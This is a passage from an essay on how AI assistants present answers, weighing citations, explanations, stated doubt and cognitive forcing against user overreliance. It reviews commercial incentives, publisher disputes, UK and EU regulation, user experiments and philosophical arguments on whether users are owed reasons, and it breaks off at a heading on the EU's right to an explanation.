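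Advertisers also have a less visible way to reach users. In Digiday's *Google expands AI search click data to publishers globally*, an unnamed publishing executive says brands are paying publishers to influence the text that language models write, not to get clicks or even citations. Suppose a manufacturer pays a website to praise its vacuum cleaner and an assistant repeats the praise. The assistant's company sold no ad, so it has none to label. A citation to the website may be the only sign of where the recommendation came from, and without it, even a suspicious user would have no source to check.

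### Customers who want more than an answer

Many professionals will pay for sources because they are responsible for the result. After the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, reliable citations were an obvious selling point for legal research tools. LexisNexis promoted its Lexis+ AI assistant as providing linked legal citations free of hallucinations. Customer demand had led the company to include citations but had not ensured that they were right. When Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested the assistant in 2024, they found that more than 17% of its answers were false or cited sources that did not support them.

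An assistant can depend on advertising and still show its sources. OpenEvidence, an assistant for doctors, is free for American clinicians, and advertising pays for it. It cites medical research in its answers and has agreements with leading journals to use their articles. Doctors would have little reason to use an assistant whose claims they couldn't trace, so the company needs citations to attract the audience its advertisers want to reach.

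Even Perplexity has played down its sources to the general public. When the publishers of the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post* sued it in October 2024, they pointed out that it had invited users to "skip the links". Perplexity was reassuring people with citations while telling them they didn't need to read the sources.

Consumers often want fuller answers too, and training on raters' preferences reinforces this. Under a flat monthly fee, each long answer adds to the company's costs but may also make the customer more likely to renew. Some companies charge more for plans with higher usage limits, so a customer who reaches the limit may upgrade. Subscriptions can therefore reward long answers and heavy use without giving a company any reason to add links. No major developer has published evidence that its subscription plans affected the length of its answers.

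### Publishers' traffic, deals and lawsuits

Publishers lose money when readers get what they need from an AI answer, but estimates of the loss vary widely. Computer Weekly's *Publishers can now opt out of Google AI summaries and training* cites a 2025 estimate by Authoritas, a search marketing company, that a site ranked first could lose about 79% of its traffic when an AI Overview appears above it. Google called the study inaccurate and said it used an unrepresentative set of searches. Five French trade groups complained to the European Commission about AI Overviews in October 2026. Journal du Net's *Les éditeurs en ligne portent plainte contre Google* cites a newspaper report in which people close to the case said that traffic had fallen generally since the July launch, by amounts that varied greatly from site to site. Rijo's *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups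 over AI Overviews* (2026) notes that the groups' public statement contains no traffic figures.

On 1 December 2026, Google began showing website owners around the world how many clicks they get from its AI features. Google says that half of the sites that appear in these features every day get a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. This figure counts every site equally, so a small site with a popular tool carries as much weight as a national newspaper. An independent check of ten sites found an average click-through rate of 2.7% in AI features and 7.1% in ordinary search, according to International Business Times' *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Both results can be true, because Google's figure is a share of sites and the independent one is an average click-through rate.

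Click-through rates from AI answers vary widely with the kind of page. Lily Ray, a search consultant, found rates often between 13% and 21% for login pages, free tools and giveaways, but close to zero for definitions, product specifications and lists of the best products. People seem to follow the links mainly to do something they can't do within the answer itself, and they rarely open the pages they could use to check a fact.

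Some sites get a substantial share of their visitors from AI answers. Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, reports that one site that withdrew from Google's AI features estimated that they had been sending it 21% of its clicks. The site may have gained some clicks on its ordinary listings after withdrawing, so its net loss may have been smaller.

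Some publishers have negotiated for links. When OpenAI licensed articles from Axel Springer, the German owner of *Politico* and *Bild*, in December 2023, it agreed that ChatGPT's answers would credit the articles and link to them. Its 2024 agreement with the *Financial Times* also included attributed summaries and links. News Corp's deal that year was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Links negotiated this way benefit the user only when a licensed publisher has the relevant evidence.

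The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. It also alleged that their products repeated recommendations from Wirecutter, its product review site, without the links that earn the newspaper a commission. Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone*, sued Google in September 2025 over AI Overviews, blaming them for a fall in traffic and revenue. Google replied that AI Overviews make Search more helpful and send traffic to a wider range of sites.

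### What competition authorities have required

The United Kingdom has gone furthest in regulating attribution. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), issued on 3 June, requires Google to let publishers withhold their content from its AI features without harming their position in ordinary results. Google must also give publishers data on how users engage with their content in AI answers. It must take reasonable steps to attribute that content clearly and accurately, and give users a clear way to reach it. Most of these duties took effect on 3 December 2026, but Google has three more months to let publishers withhold individual pages.

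Google had argued that it didn't need an attribution rule because it had good reason to credit its sources. Under the draft rule, the CMA would have looked at which sources made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google warned that this might force it to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable pages and so reduce clicks. That is a reasonable concern, since few users will work through a long list of links. The CMA dropped the phrase "significant contribution". Many publishers had asked for "prominent" attribution or a minimum standard, but the final wording lets Google take account of the user's experience, the variety of sources and "design aesthetics".

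The CMA also dropped a proposal that would have led Google to publish measurements of the factual accuracy of its AI answers. Google had objected that these would reveal sensitive information to competitors. The CMA accepted that publishing figures for Google alone could put it at an unfair disadvantage, and said it had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than similar services. Google must still explain how it checks and measures accuracy. The figures would have been useful to users, though, because someone who knows that an assistant gets one answer in ten wrong can better judge how far to trust an answer that comes without a source.

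Crediting every page the model used does not ensure that those pages support each claim. One of the CMA's stated aims is for users to be able to test what they read, and the word "accurately" may help. But the duty requires only reasonable steps and sets no minimum share of claims that a source must support. It also applies only to Google Search, not to ChatGPT, Claude or Perplexity.

Publishers doubt that they can risk using Google's new AI opt-out. In Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*, Stuart Forrest, formerly of the magazine publisher Bauer, objected that Google included sites by default and gave them no click data to judge the risk by. Google has since released that data. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that manages advertising for websites, called the option "nonsensical" and doubted that anyone would choose it. If a publisher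 withdraws, Google can still answer the question from someone else's article. If many of the best sources withdrew, users could get an equally confident summary based on weaker evidence.

The European Commission has focused on payment and consent. In December 2025 it opened an investigation into whether Google had abused a dominant position by using publishers' content for AI answers without appropriate payment, and without letting them refuse unless they gave up their place in Search. The Commission's *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google* does not mention attribution. Google replied that the case "risks stifling innovation" (Chan, *Google illegally scraped the web to fix its AI problems*, 2025). In July 2026 the Commission asked publishers whether they would use Google's new control (Reuters, *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's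 AI search opt-out*, in The Express Tribune, 2026). By late 2026 the Commission had not issued an attribution rule like the British one.

Payment is under discussion elsewhere too. In August, a French press association asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*, 2026). Turkey's authority has ordered interim measures so that terms for news publishers reflect the economic value of their content (Daily Sabah, *Turkish competition body probes Google over AI features in search*, 2026). The CMA decided to wait a year before considering fair payment terms (CMA, *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK*, 2026).

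Google's response to the British rule is some of the clearest evidence that outside pressure changed a product. Google added a tag to links in AI answers that tells a website when a visitor came from one. The CMA had required this kind of referral information, and Google added the tag only for users in the United Kingdom, the only country with such a rule. Google also announced its control for publishers on the day the CMA imposed the duty, and released the click data two days before the deadline. The timing alone might not show that the CMA caused these two changes, because Google is offering both features worldwide and neither of its posts about the click data mentions the CMA. Google has also added more links within the text of its answers, but it says it did this to encourage people to visit websites, and there is no similar sign that the CMA caused it.

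### Which justifications survive

Companies have less reason to remove explanations than any other kind of justification. Explanations cost a fraction of a cent in most products, people tend to like them, and they give users no reason to leave. Many products no longer show full reasoning traces, mainly because companies want to keep them from rivals or make the display easier to read. Links are more vulnerable to commercial pressure, since finding good sources costs money and every unpaid link gives users a way to leave the product.

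Even so, companies have mostly kept their links. Google shows references with most AI answers, professional users insist on them, and licensing contracts and the CMA now require some of them. But people have less reason to click because the summary already seems complete. Commercial pressures favour answers that people feel no need to leave. Except in speech, where brevity is unavoidable, these answers may be long, and they may include links that hardly anyone opens.

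A company could make errors harder for users to catch by keeping explanations, which make answers more convincing, while making sources easy to ignore. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources lowered agreement with wrong answers, but adding an explanation removed most of that benefit. Companies have the strongest reason to keep sources prominent when they sell to lawyers, doctors and other customers who would suffer the consequences of a mistake themselves and can switch to a competitor. Someone using a free assistant may never find out that an answer was wrong, so the company has less reason to make its sources prominent.

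## Designs between a bare answer and a full justification

To help users catch more errors, a company could add a few words expressing doubt, ask users for their own answer first, or place one line of the source beside the claim. Each gives users less text to be persuaded by than a full explanation does. The tests so far mostly used models from 2023 and 2024 or simulated assistants, and several designs that sound sensible have not been tested directly.

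### Words of doubt

A phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" could help people tell right answers from wrong ones, either by marking the answers most likely to be wrong or by reminding people to check. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested such phrases on 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers chose questions so that half the answers were wrong. Participants could follow the links or search the web.

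One group saw the AI's answers unchanged. In two other groups, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but"). A fourth group had no AI. Accuracy was 63.9% without hedges, 72.8% with first-person hedges and 67.9% with impersonal ones, but only the first-person gain was significant. People without the AI did about as well as the best group with it (74.2%), since nearly all of them searched the web and no AI answers misled them.

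An exploratory analysis separates right answers from wrong ones:

| Answers shown | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 |
| "I'm not sure" group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 |
| "I'm not sure" group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 |
| "It's not clear" group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 |
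| "It's not clear" group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 |

People in the "I'm not sure" group resisted wrong answers better, even when those answers came without the phrase. The phrase therefore seems to have worked largely as a general reminder that the assistant could be wrong. Because it was added at random, it couldn't help people tell which answers to doubt.

An assistant that could estimate its chance of being wrong could place its hedges better. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered accuracy by 3.0 points when the answer was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the answer was wrong. By those figures, hedging raises accuracy on average when the answer's chance of being right is below 8.4/11.4, or about 74%. For the impersonal wording, the threshold is about 57%. Both thresholds are rough, but they suggest leaving hedges off answers that are very likely right.

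If people responded to hedges as they did here, they would accept 48% of an assistant's wrong answers even if it hedged all of them and none of its right ones. They might take hedges more seriously once they learned that the hedges were reliable. The reanalysis by Steyvers and colleagues, in which stated certainty matched the model's confidence, gives some reason to expect this.

The first-person wording also lowered people's willingness to use the system, from 3.25 out of 5 without hedges to 2.91, but the impersonal wording did not. Li and Aral likewise found that displaying confidence lowered trust, whether the confidence was high or low. A company that chose its wording by satisfaction scores would probably drop the first-person version, even though it prevented the most errors.

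### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

A design can reduce overreliance simply by making people ignore advice, including good advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tried to separate that effect from a real improvement. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers counted only cases where the first answer differed from the advice.

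One group saw the advice as written. A second saw it with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw words in pink or red where the model had given its chosen word a low probability, below about 61% for pink and 37% for red. The fourth got an argument or a calculation that stopped short of stating the answer, so they had to work it out. These are the results for the logic questions:

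| Form of the advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 21 |

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced how often people followed bad advice, but people also seemed to follow good advice less often. Bo and colleagues judge overall reliance by the ratio of the first column to the second, and only the disclaimer raised it significantly (p = 0.04). They made twelve such comparisons across the two tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, so one p-value this low could easily be due to chance. None of the designs raised the ratio on the jars.

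Leaving the answer implicit did the most harm on the jars, where people had to finish the calculation themselves. The share who moved their estimate at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they spent on their first estimate.

People who saw highlighted advice rated it as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice. Highlighting may have failed because a low word probability doesn't necessarily mean that a fact is doubtful. When either "about" or "roughly" would fit, a model gives neither a high probability, though the choice makes no difference to the reader.

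The disclaimer's result is attractive because it took almost no extra time. Because the disclaimer was the same on every answer, it could help only by making people think harder. Each participant saw it just four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a warning they see constantly. That would limit the value of the permanent notices that chat products already display.

### Making people think first

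A more forceful design withholds the assistant's answer until the user has thought about the question. Researchers call this *cognitive forcing*, a term from medicine, where checklists and pauses prompt doctors to think before making a diagnosis. Users who have already formed a view should notice when the assistant disagrees and be able to compare its reasons with their own.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, which was right on 75% of the meals, suggested swaps and explained them. Some people had to choose before they saw its suggestion and could then change their minds. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. Comparison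 groups saw the suggestion and explanation immediately.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 48% of the time with forcing and 64% without. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time with forcing and 8% without, but people with no AI found it 49% of the time. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly.

Across all the meals, people found the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right. With a more accurate assistant, that loss would outweigh the gain unless accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

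Participants found the forcing designs more complex, though they did not like or trust them significantly less on average. The people who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. Those who said they enjoyed demanding mental work improved most with forcing but liked it significantly less. The delay alone would annoy many users of a chat assistant, since waiting 30 seconds on each of 20 questions a day adds up to ten minutes. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only where it is likely to change the decision, which again requires a system that can detect when it may be wrong.

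The evidence from language models is discouraging so far. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for tasks such as tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

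The paper concludes that the assumption questions were the most effective at reducing overreliance. But the only significant difference was between those questions and the what-if questions, and neither differed significantly from the control group. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback with the assumption questions were less than half those in the control group. The two analyses conflict, so the experiment is not good evidence that either exercise helps.

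Forcing has failed elsewhere too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Everyone in Bo's experiment committed to an answer before seeing GPT-4o's, yet those who saw the plain advice still followed 56% of the bad advice on the logic questions. Committing first may have reduced overreliance somewhat, but Bo had no group that skipped this step for comparison.

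### Questions and opposing arguments

An assistant could also ask the user a question instead of giving an explanation. Suppose a user reads an argument that cameras prevent crime because a city's crime rate fell after it installed them. The assistant could explain that something else may have caused the fall, or it could ask whether anything else changed in the city that year. The question leaves the last step of the reasoning to the user, which makes it harder to agree without thinking.

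In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. People who got questions from an AI were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than people who got explanations or no feedback. This shows that questions can help people reason about someone else's argument. But the AI behind both the questions and the explanations was always correct, so the experiment doesn't show that questions help people catch the assistant's own mistakes. A question based on a mistaken analysis could direct attention to the wrong place.

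Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of guidance for designers, recommends such questions and cites Danry's result. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with a product's actual users.

Experts may have little use for questions. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2026), six spine specialists tried a program that predicted how well treatments for back pain would work and asked questions about each case, such as whether the patient's age mattered. The specialists said that the questions mostly covered things they already considered or thought unimportant. They saw more value in them as reminders at the end of a tiring day, or for beginners. When the researchers had a language model write the questions, a few mentioned measurements, such as haemoglobin levels,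 that were not in the patients' data. Readers may be less likely to check for invented details in a question than in an answer.

Showing arguments for and against an answer is another way to avoid pushing people towards one conclusion. Experiments by Si and colleagues and by Palod and colleagues suggest that this can reduce overreliance, but people have to read and judge a second argument.

A more selective design explains only the mistake the user is likely to make. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, predicted what a person would probably choose and explained how the AI's choice differed. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved the decisions people later made without the AI more than ordinary explanations did, and decisions made with the AI were no less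 accurate. Acceptance rates don't measure this benefit. People who have learned more about a subject should be better at spotting errors in it, although the experiment measured their own decisions and not how well they judged the AI's.

### Reasons on request and quoted lines

An assistant can also show a short answer with a button that opens the reasons. People who want to check the reasons can open them, and everyone else avoids a paragraph that might persuade them without informing them. In the Theta experiment, about 70% of people who saw a bare answer wanted to ask more, so many might press the button.

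There is little direct evidence for this design. The click-to-see version in Buçinca's 2021 experiment comes closest, but it hid the answer as well as the reasons, so we can't tell from it what hiding only the reasons would do. People who open an explanation may also find it as persuasive as one they see by default. The button would then reduce overreliance mainly among people who never press it, and they would also miss any help the reasons might have given.

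Showing only part of the reasoning has had mixed results. According to *AI Watchdog*, one study found that people relied less on wrong answers when shown partial solutions than when shown no explanation, but that complete solutions worked better still. A partial solution may leave out the step that would have revealed the mistake.

A quoted passage beside the claim makes the claim quicker to check, because the reader can compare two sentences on the same screen without opening a page and searching it. Warren's and Si's experiments put evidence in front of people or one click away, but neither tested a single quoted line. The display could also mark which words in the quotation correspond to which words in the claim. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes methods that link parts of a claim to parts of the evidence, though these methods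 are meant to show what influenced the model.

Expressing doubt and giving sources might also work well together, since the doubt could give people a reason to open the source. Sohn, Hong and Park tried this combination in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study for a workshop in November 2025. Participants asked a chatbot trivia questions, such as what "astasia" means. Some answers began with "I'm not sure". Every answer had a button that opened a source, which either supported the answer or was unrelated to it.

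People opened the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones. After opening it, they adopted about 58% of answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one. Across all answers, hedging lowered adoption by 10 percentage points when the source was unrelated and by about 7 when it matched.

These numbers come from six people, with no significance tests. The published figures also imply that people who did not open the source adopted nearly every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a matching one, although they could not have known which was which. This gap is most likely due to chance or to differences between the questions, and either could also explain the 3-point difference in the effect of hedging. Sohn and colleagues did not report adoption separately for right and wrong answers, so the pilot doesn't measure discrimination.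 The increase in checking is large enough to justify a proper experiment, but it is too early to design a product around it.

### A question about a dose

Suppose someone with a bad toothache asks whether it is safe to take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets every four hours, day and night. An assistant could combine several of these designs in one reply:

| Part | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Short answer | No. An adult should take no more than eight of these tablets in 24 hours. |
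| Stated confidence | I'm sure of this limit for most adults, but not for anyone who weighs under 50 kg or has liver disease. |
| Quoted source line | Packet leaflet: "Do not take more than 8 tablets in 24 hours." |
| Reasons, on request | Two tablets every four hours makes twelve a day, or 6 g. The limit is 4 g, and more can damage the liver. |

The three visible parts come to fewer than 50 words, which take about 12 seconds to read.

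Of the four parts, the stated doubt has the most direct support, because Kim and colleagues tested similar wording on medical questions. But they hedged whole answers, while this reply limits its doubt to particular patients. That should be more useful but remains untested. The words "I'm sure" have no such support. Kim and colleagues warn that first-person statements of confidence could increase overreliance, so stating the doubt without the assurance may be safer.

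The source line has indirect support. Sources alone reduced agreement with wrong answers in the Theta experiment, and people in the earlier ChatGPT sessions told Kim and colleagues that broken links or disreputable sources made them less confident. The main reason to quote the line on screen is to save time. Suppose the assistant is right 99% of the time and checks never fail. By the earlier formula, a ten-second comparison with the quotation is worthwhile if a right answer is worth more than about 17 minutes of the user's time, while a five-minute search is worthwhile only if it is worth more than eight hours. A safe dose may well be worth that much, but people in pain may not stop to do the calculation.

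Keeping the reasons behind a button may help, but this isn't established. The best argument for it is that explanations cancelled most of the benefit of Theta's sources when the answer was wrong. These reasons are easy to check, however, because anyone can multiply two tablets by six doses. An assistant might do better to show a short calculation like this one immediately and hide only the longer medical background.

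The reply could still mislead the user, even with an accurate quotation that supports the answer. Suppose the assistant answers "Yes" and quotes a line from the same leaflet that allows one or two tablets every four to six hours. The user sees that the quotation matches the answer and takes 6 g a day, which is 50% over the limit. The leaflet may state the daily maximum in the next sentence. A quotation is therefore safer if the assistant includes the surrounding sentences and links to the full leaflet, and for a dose it should always include the maximum.

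## Whether users are owed reasons

In the paracetamol example, the reasons are there to prevent a mistake. Some people would say that companies owe users reasons even when the answer is right. This is a moral claim, so experiments can't settle it on their own. The duty might be to show reasons with every answer, or only to supply them when a user asks. An objection to showing reasons every time may not apply to supplying them on request.

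### Arguments for a duty

The most familiar argument starts from who suffers when an answer is wrong:

1. People act on an assistant's answers and bear the cost of its mistakes.
2. They can protect themselves only if they can check an answer, dispute it, or learn enough to manage without it.
3. They need reasons to do any of these things.

Therefore, whoever supplies the answer owes them reasons.

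A critic can reply that people don't need the assistant's own reasons to check its answers. Yazan's participants nearly always ran their own searches. Checking doesn't reliably help either. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), 22 people each did four tasks using web search and a chatbot. Some tried to verify what they read, for instance by asking the chatbot for studies, but this had almost no correlation with getting the right answer (0.03). With only 88 sessions, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.18 to 0.24. People may also check most when a question is hard, which would hide a benefit.

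The argument for giving reasons is stronger when users want to dispute an answer or learn from it. If an assistant says only that a medicine is safe, a user with kidney disease can't object that the answer assumed healthy kidneys. In a 2024 study by Buçinca and colleagues, contrastive explanations improved the decisions people later made without the AI.

Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, argued in his 1995 article *Giving Reasons* that giving a reason creates a commitment, because a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. A judge who dismisses a claim because it arrived late implies that late claims fail, and would have to explain allowing the next one. Other people can use this commitment to predict later decisions and to complain about inconsistent ones. Suppose an assistant warns someone taking warfarin, a blood thinner, not to take ibuprofen, because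 anti-inflammatory painkillers raise the risk of bleeding. It should then give the same warning about naproxen, another painkiller of that kind. If it had said only "no", the user would have no basis for expecting the second warning.

But an assistant may not keep such a commitment. It can give different reasons in different conversations, and nobody will compare them. Hong and Roth's volunteers hardly got better at predicting GPT-4's next answer after reading its explanation. Schauer's argument therefore applies better to the company, which can test whether its model's answers fit the model's stated reasons and correct the model if they don't. Even in court, juries usually give no reasons for their verdicts, and most people don't think this wrongs the defendant.

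The remaining argument concerns what a single answer leaves out. In *The dilemma of the direct answer*, Potthast, Hagen and Stein (2020) argue that direct answers in search have greater drawbacks than one might expect, even though people seem to prefer them. In *Conversational Search* (2020), a report from a research seminar, Potthast describes these drawbacks as a greater risk of error and "a reduced hypothesis space for decision making", meaning that people consider fewer possibilities. Potthast adds that voice assistants usually don't indicate that other answers exist.

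The argument is that good sources often disagree, or the right answer depends on who is asking. A single answer can hide both, and people can't choose between options they don't know about, so the assistant owes them at least a sign that there is a choice.

In the University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022), the linguist Emily Bender describes a friend who waited a long time on hold to speak to a nurse, who couldn't help because the friend was on the wrong medical plan. Bender says that a page of links would have shown that there were different plans. Shah and Bender argue more broadly in *Situating Search* (2022) that when a search system takes over looking through sources, people get worse at verifying information and judging sources, and make fewer chance discoveries.

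Shah and Bender argued that language models only imitate the form of language and so can't reason, an objection that has lost most of its force against current models. Their point about search doesn't depend on it, but an assistant can now handle disagreement better than a page of links, which many people never read past the first result. It can summarise both sides or ask which medical plan the user is on, as Bender says a person might have done. So the argument supports a duty to disclose disagreement and missing facts, which is narrower than a duty to give reasons. It also has little bearing on simple lookups such as "How tall is Mt. Fuji?", which Shah and Bender distinguish from questions whose answers depend on the user, such as how to prepare for climbing it.

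### Deferring to experts

People accept a great deal from doctors, mechanics and encyclopedias without hearing the reasons. The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that this is rational:

1. Nobody has time to examine the evidence for more than a fraction of what they believe.
2. On many subjects, laypeople could not judge an expert's evidence even if they saw it.
3. The expert's view is less likely to be wrong than a view that laypeople work out for themselves.

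Hardwig argues that people can have good reason to believe something without having any of the evidence for it, as long as they have good reason to think that an expert has it. He says it is sometimes irrational to insist on thinking for oneself.

Experts also rely on results they can't check themselves. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps another 50, and many of its authors would not know how a particular number had been reached. If physicists can't check their own paper line by line, it seems odd to say that every user of an assistant is owed reasons they can assess.

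However, Hardwig's argument requires that laypeople have good reason to trust the expert. They can find out about the expert's training or ask other experts, but the chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. An assistant that gives only an answer shows users none of that chain. If it names its source, a patient who can't follow a drug trial can still see whether a warning comes from a medicines regulator or a company selling supplements. Hardwig's argument therefore counts against a duty to explain, but it gives users a claim to know the source.

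Hardwig also allows two exceptions, and both matter for assistants. First, people may refuse to defer to an expert who is dishonest or has an interest in what they believe. Hardwig thinks such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the argument. A user who asks an ad-funded assistant to recommend a product, and gets no reasons, would struggle to detect a bias. The second exception is when experts disagree. Laypeople then have no good way to choose between the experts and should suspend judgement if they can, which requires knowing about the disagreement.

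### When reasons do harm

If a duty to give reasons is meant to protect users, it can't require reasons that make them worse off. On this view, a company serves users better by saying less when an explanation would persuade them without informing them.

One reply is that the same explanations also help people accept right answers, and in the Theta experiment that benefit was larger at most levels of accuracy. Another is that adults can decide whether they want to hear an argument, and a company with its own interests is a poor judge of what they can handle. The objection gives a company reason not to display an explanation, but hardly any reason to refuse one to a user who asks. It is also weak against reasons that people can easily check, such as a short calculation.

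### Trusting a record instead

People could also trust an assistant because it has done well in tests. The argument is that someone who asks a factual question mainly needs a correct answer, and tests on questions with known answers measure how often the assistant gives one. A good test record therefore justifies trust better than an explanation does, because an explanation can be plausible even when the answer is wrong.

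Some philosophers have used this argument to defend medical AI that makes accurate diagnoses but can't explain them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the plausible theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. Causes are often less well understood in medicine than in engineering, so a tested result can be more secure than the theory behind it.

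Critics reply that a diagnosis helps only if a doctor interprets it properly and the patient acts on it, so a less accurate system that people understand could lead to better health. That is possible, but it needs testing in each case, since people often do worse with AI help than the AI does alone.

The comparison with medicine also sets a demanding standard. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and defenders of unexplained medical AI would likewise confine each system to the tasks on which it has proved accurate. A chat assistant will answer almost anything, and its overall accuracy can hide a large difference between easy and hard questions. Suppose nine out of ten questions are easy and the assistant gets 99% of them right, but it gets only 60% of the hard ones right. Its overall accuracy is about 95%. A user who relies on that figure for a hard question will expect a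 5% chance of error, but the actual chance is 40%.

Users would therefore need published error rates for the kind of question they are asking. To show with 95% confidence that an assistant is wrong less than 1% of the time on one kind of question, the assistant must answer about 300 representative questions without an error. For a rate below 0.1%, it must answer about 3,000. Testers would have to repeat the work for each new model, and perhaps for each product built on it, because the same model can be wrong more or less often when it is told to be brief or has no search tool.

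Such a record might resemble the results in *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (2024), which found that 10 to 15% of search engine results answered a health question incorrectly. Only 60 to 70% answered correctly, largely because many pages didn't answer the question at all. Figures like these are useful to a reader because they cover one kind of question and separate wrong answers from missing ones. But they describe search engines from a few years ago, not a current assistant.

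Users of assistants mostly don't have this information. Developers publish scores on standard tests, but the tests often consist of exam questions or tasks chosen to be difficult, and the scores don't appear beside the answers. Outside audits, such as the EBU's study of news, cover a few products at one point in time. In Britain, the CMA dropped its proposal on publishing the accuracy of Google's AI answers. Personal experience is a poor substitute because people know only about the mistakes they noticed.

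Even an ideal record of an assistant's accuracy would not show users which answers are wrong. To identify those, users need something specific to each answer, such as a source, a calculation or a well-placed warning. The record is enough when an occasional error would do the user little harm.

### A date, a drug and a mortgage

These arguments give little support to a duty to explain every answer. What a user is owed depends on what they are asking.

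If someone asks when the Battle of Hastings took place, "14 October 1066" is enough. An explanation could add little except that historians agree, and a mistake would rarely matter. Participants in *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations* (2024) said they would not need explanations when they wanted a single, unambiguous answer. They wanted short explanations for tasks that called for deeper engagement. The paper also warns that people trust the answer boxes in search results too much, so a link is still useful for anyone who doubts the date.

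Some dates need a short explanation. The Battle of the Boyne took place on 1 July 1690 by the calendar then in use in Ireland, which is 11 July in the modern calendar, and people in Northern Ireland commemorate it on 12 July. An assistant that gives only one of these dates may leave the user thinking the others are mistakes.

Someone on warfarin who asks whether ibuprofen interacts with it probably can't assess the pharmacology, so Hardwig's argument for deferring to experts applies. They still need to know who issued the warning, and a link to official guidance gives them something to show a pharmacist. They also know things the assistant doesn't, such as what other medicines they take and whether they have had a stomach ulcer, so the assistant should ask about these or state what its answer assumes.

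A short reason is useful here too, because a user who hears only that ibuprofen is unsafe may take naproxen instead. A sentence saying that the warning also covers other anti-inflammatory painkillers could prevent that. A good track record alone isn't enough, because a wrong answer could do serious harm. If 10,000 people asked such questions each day and the assistant was right 99% of the time, 100 of them would get a wrong answer.

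When an assistant recommends a mortgage, testers could check its arithmetic, but they couldn't mark the recommendation right or wrong in advance. Whether a two-year or a five-year fixed rate works out better depends on future interest rates and on the borrower's life. Suppose the assistant recommends a five-year deal on a £200,000 loan, with a 3% charge for leaving early. If the borrower moves house after three years and can't transfer the mortgage, that charge could come to about £5,600. The deal may still suit someone who couldn't afford higher payments if rates rose.

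Deferring to an expert doesn't work well when choosing a mortgage, because the borrower knows more than any expert about their own plans and how much risk they can bear. Experts may also disagree about where rates are heading, and a company that earns money from lenders would have an interest in which mortgage the borrower chooses. The borrower can't decide without reasons, so an assistant that names one mortgage without giving them has left out most of the answer.

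### The EU's right to an explanation

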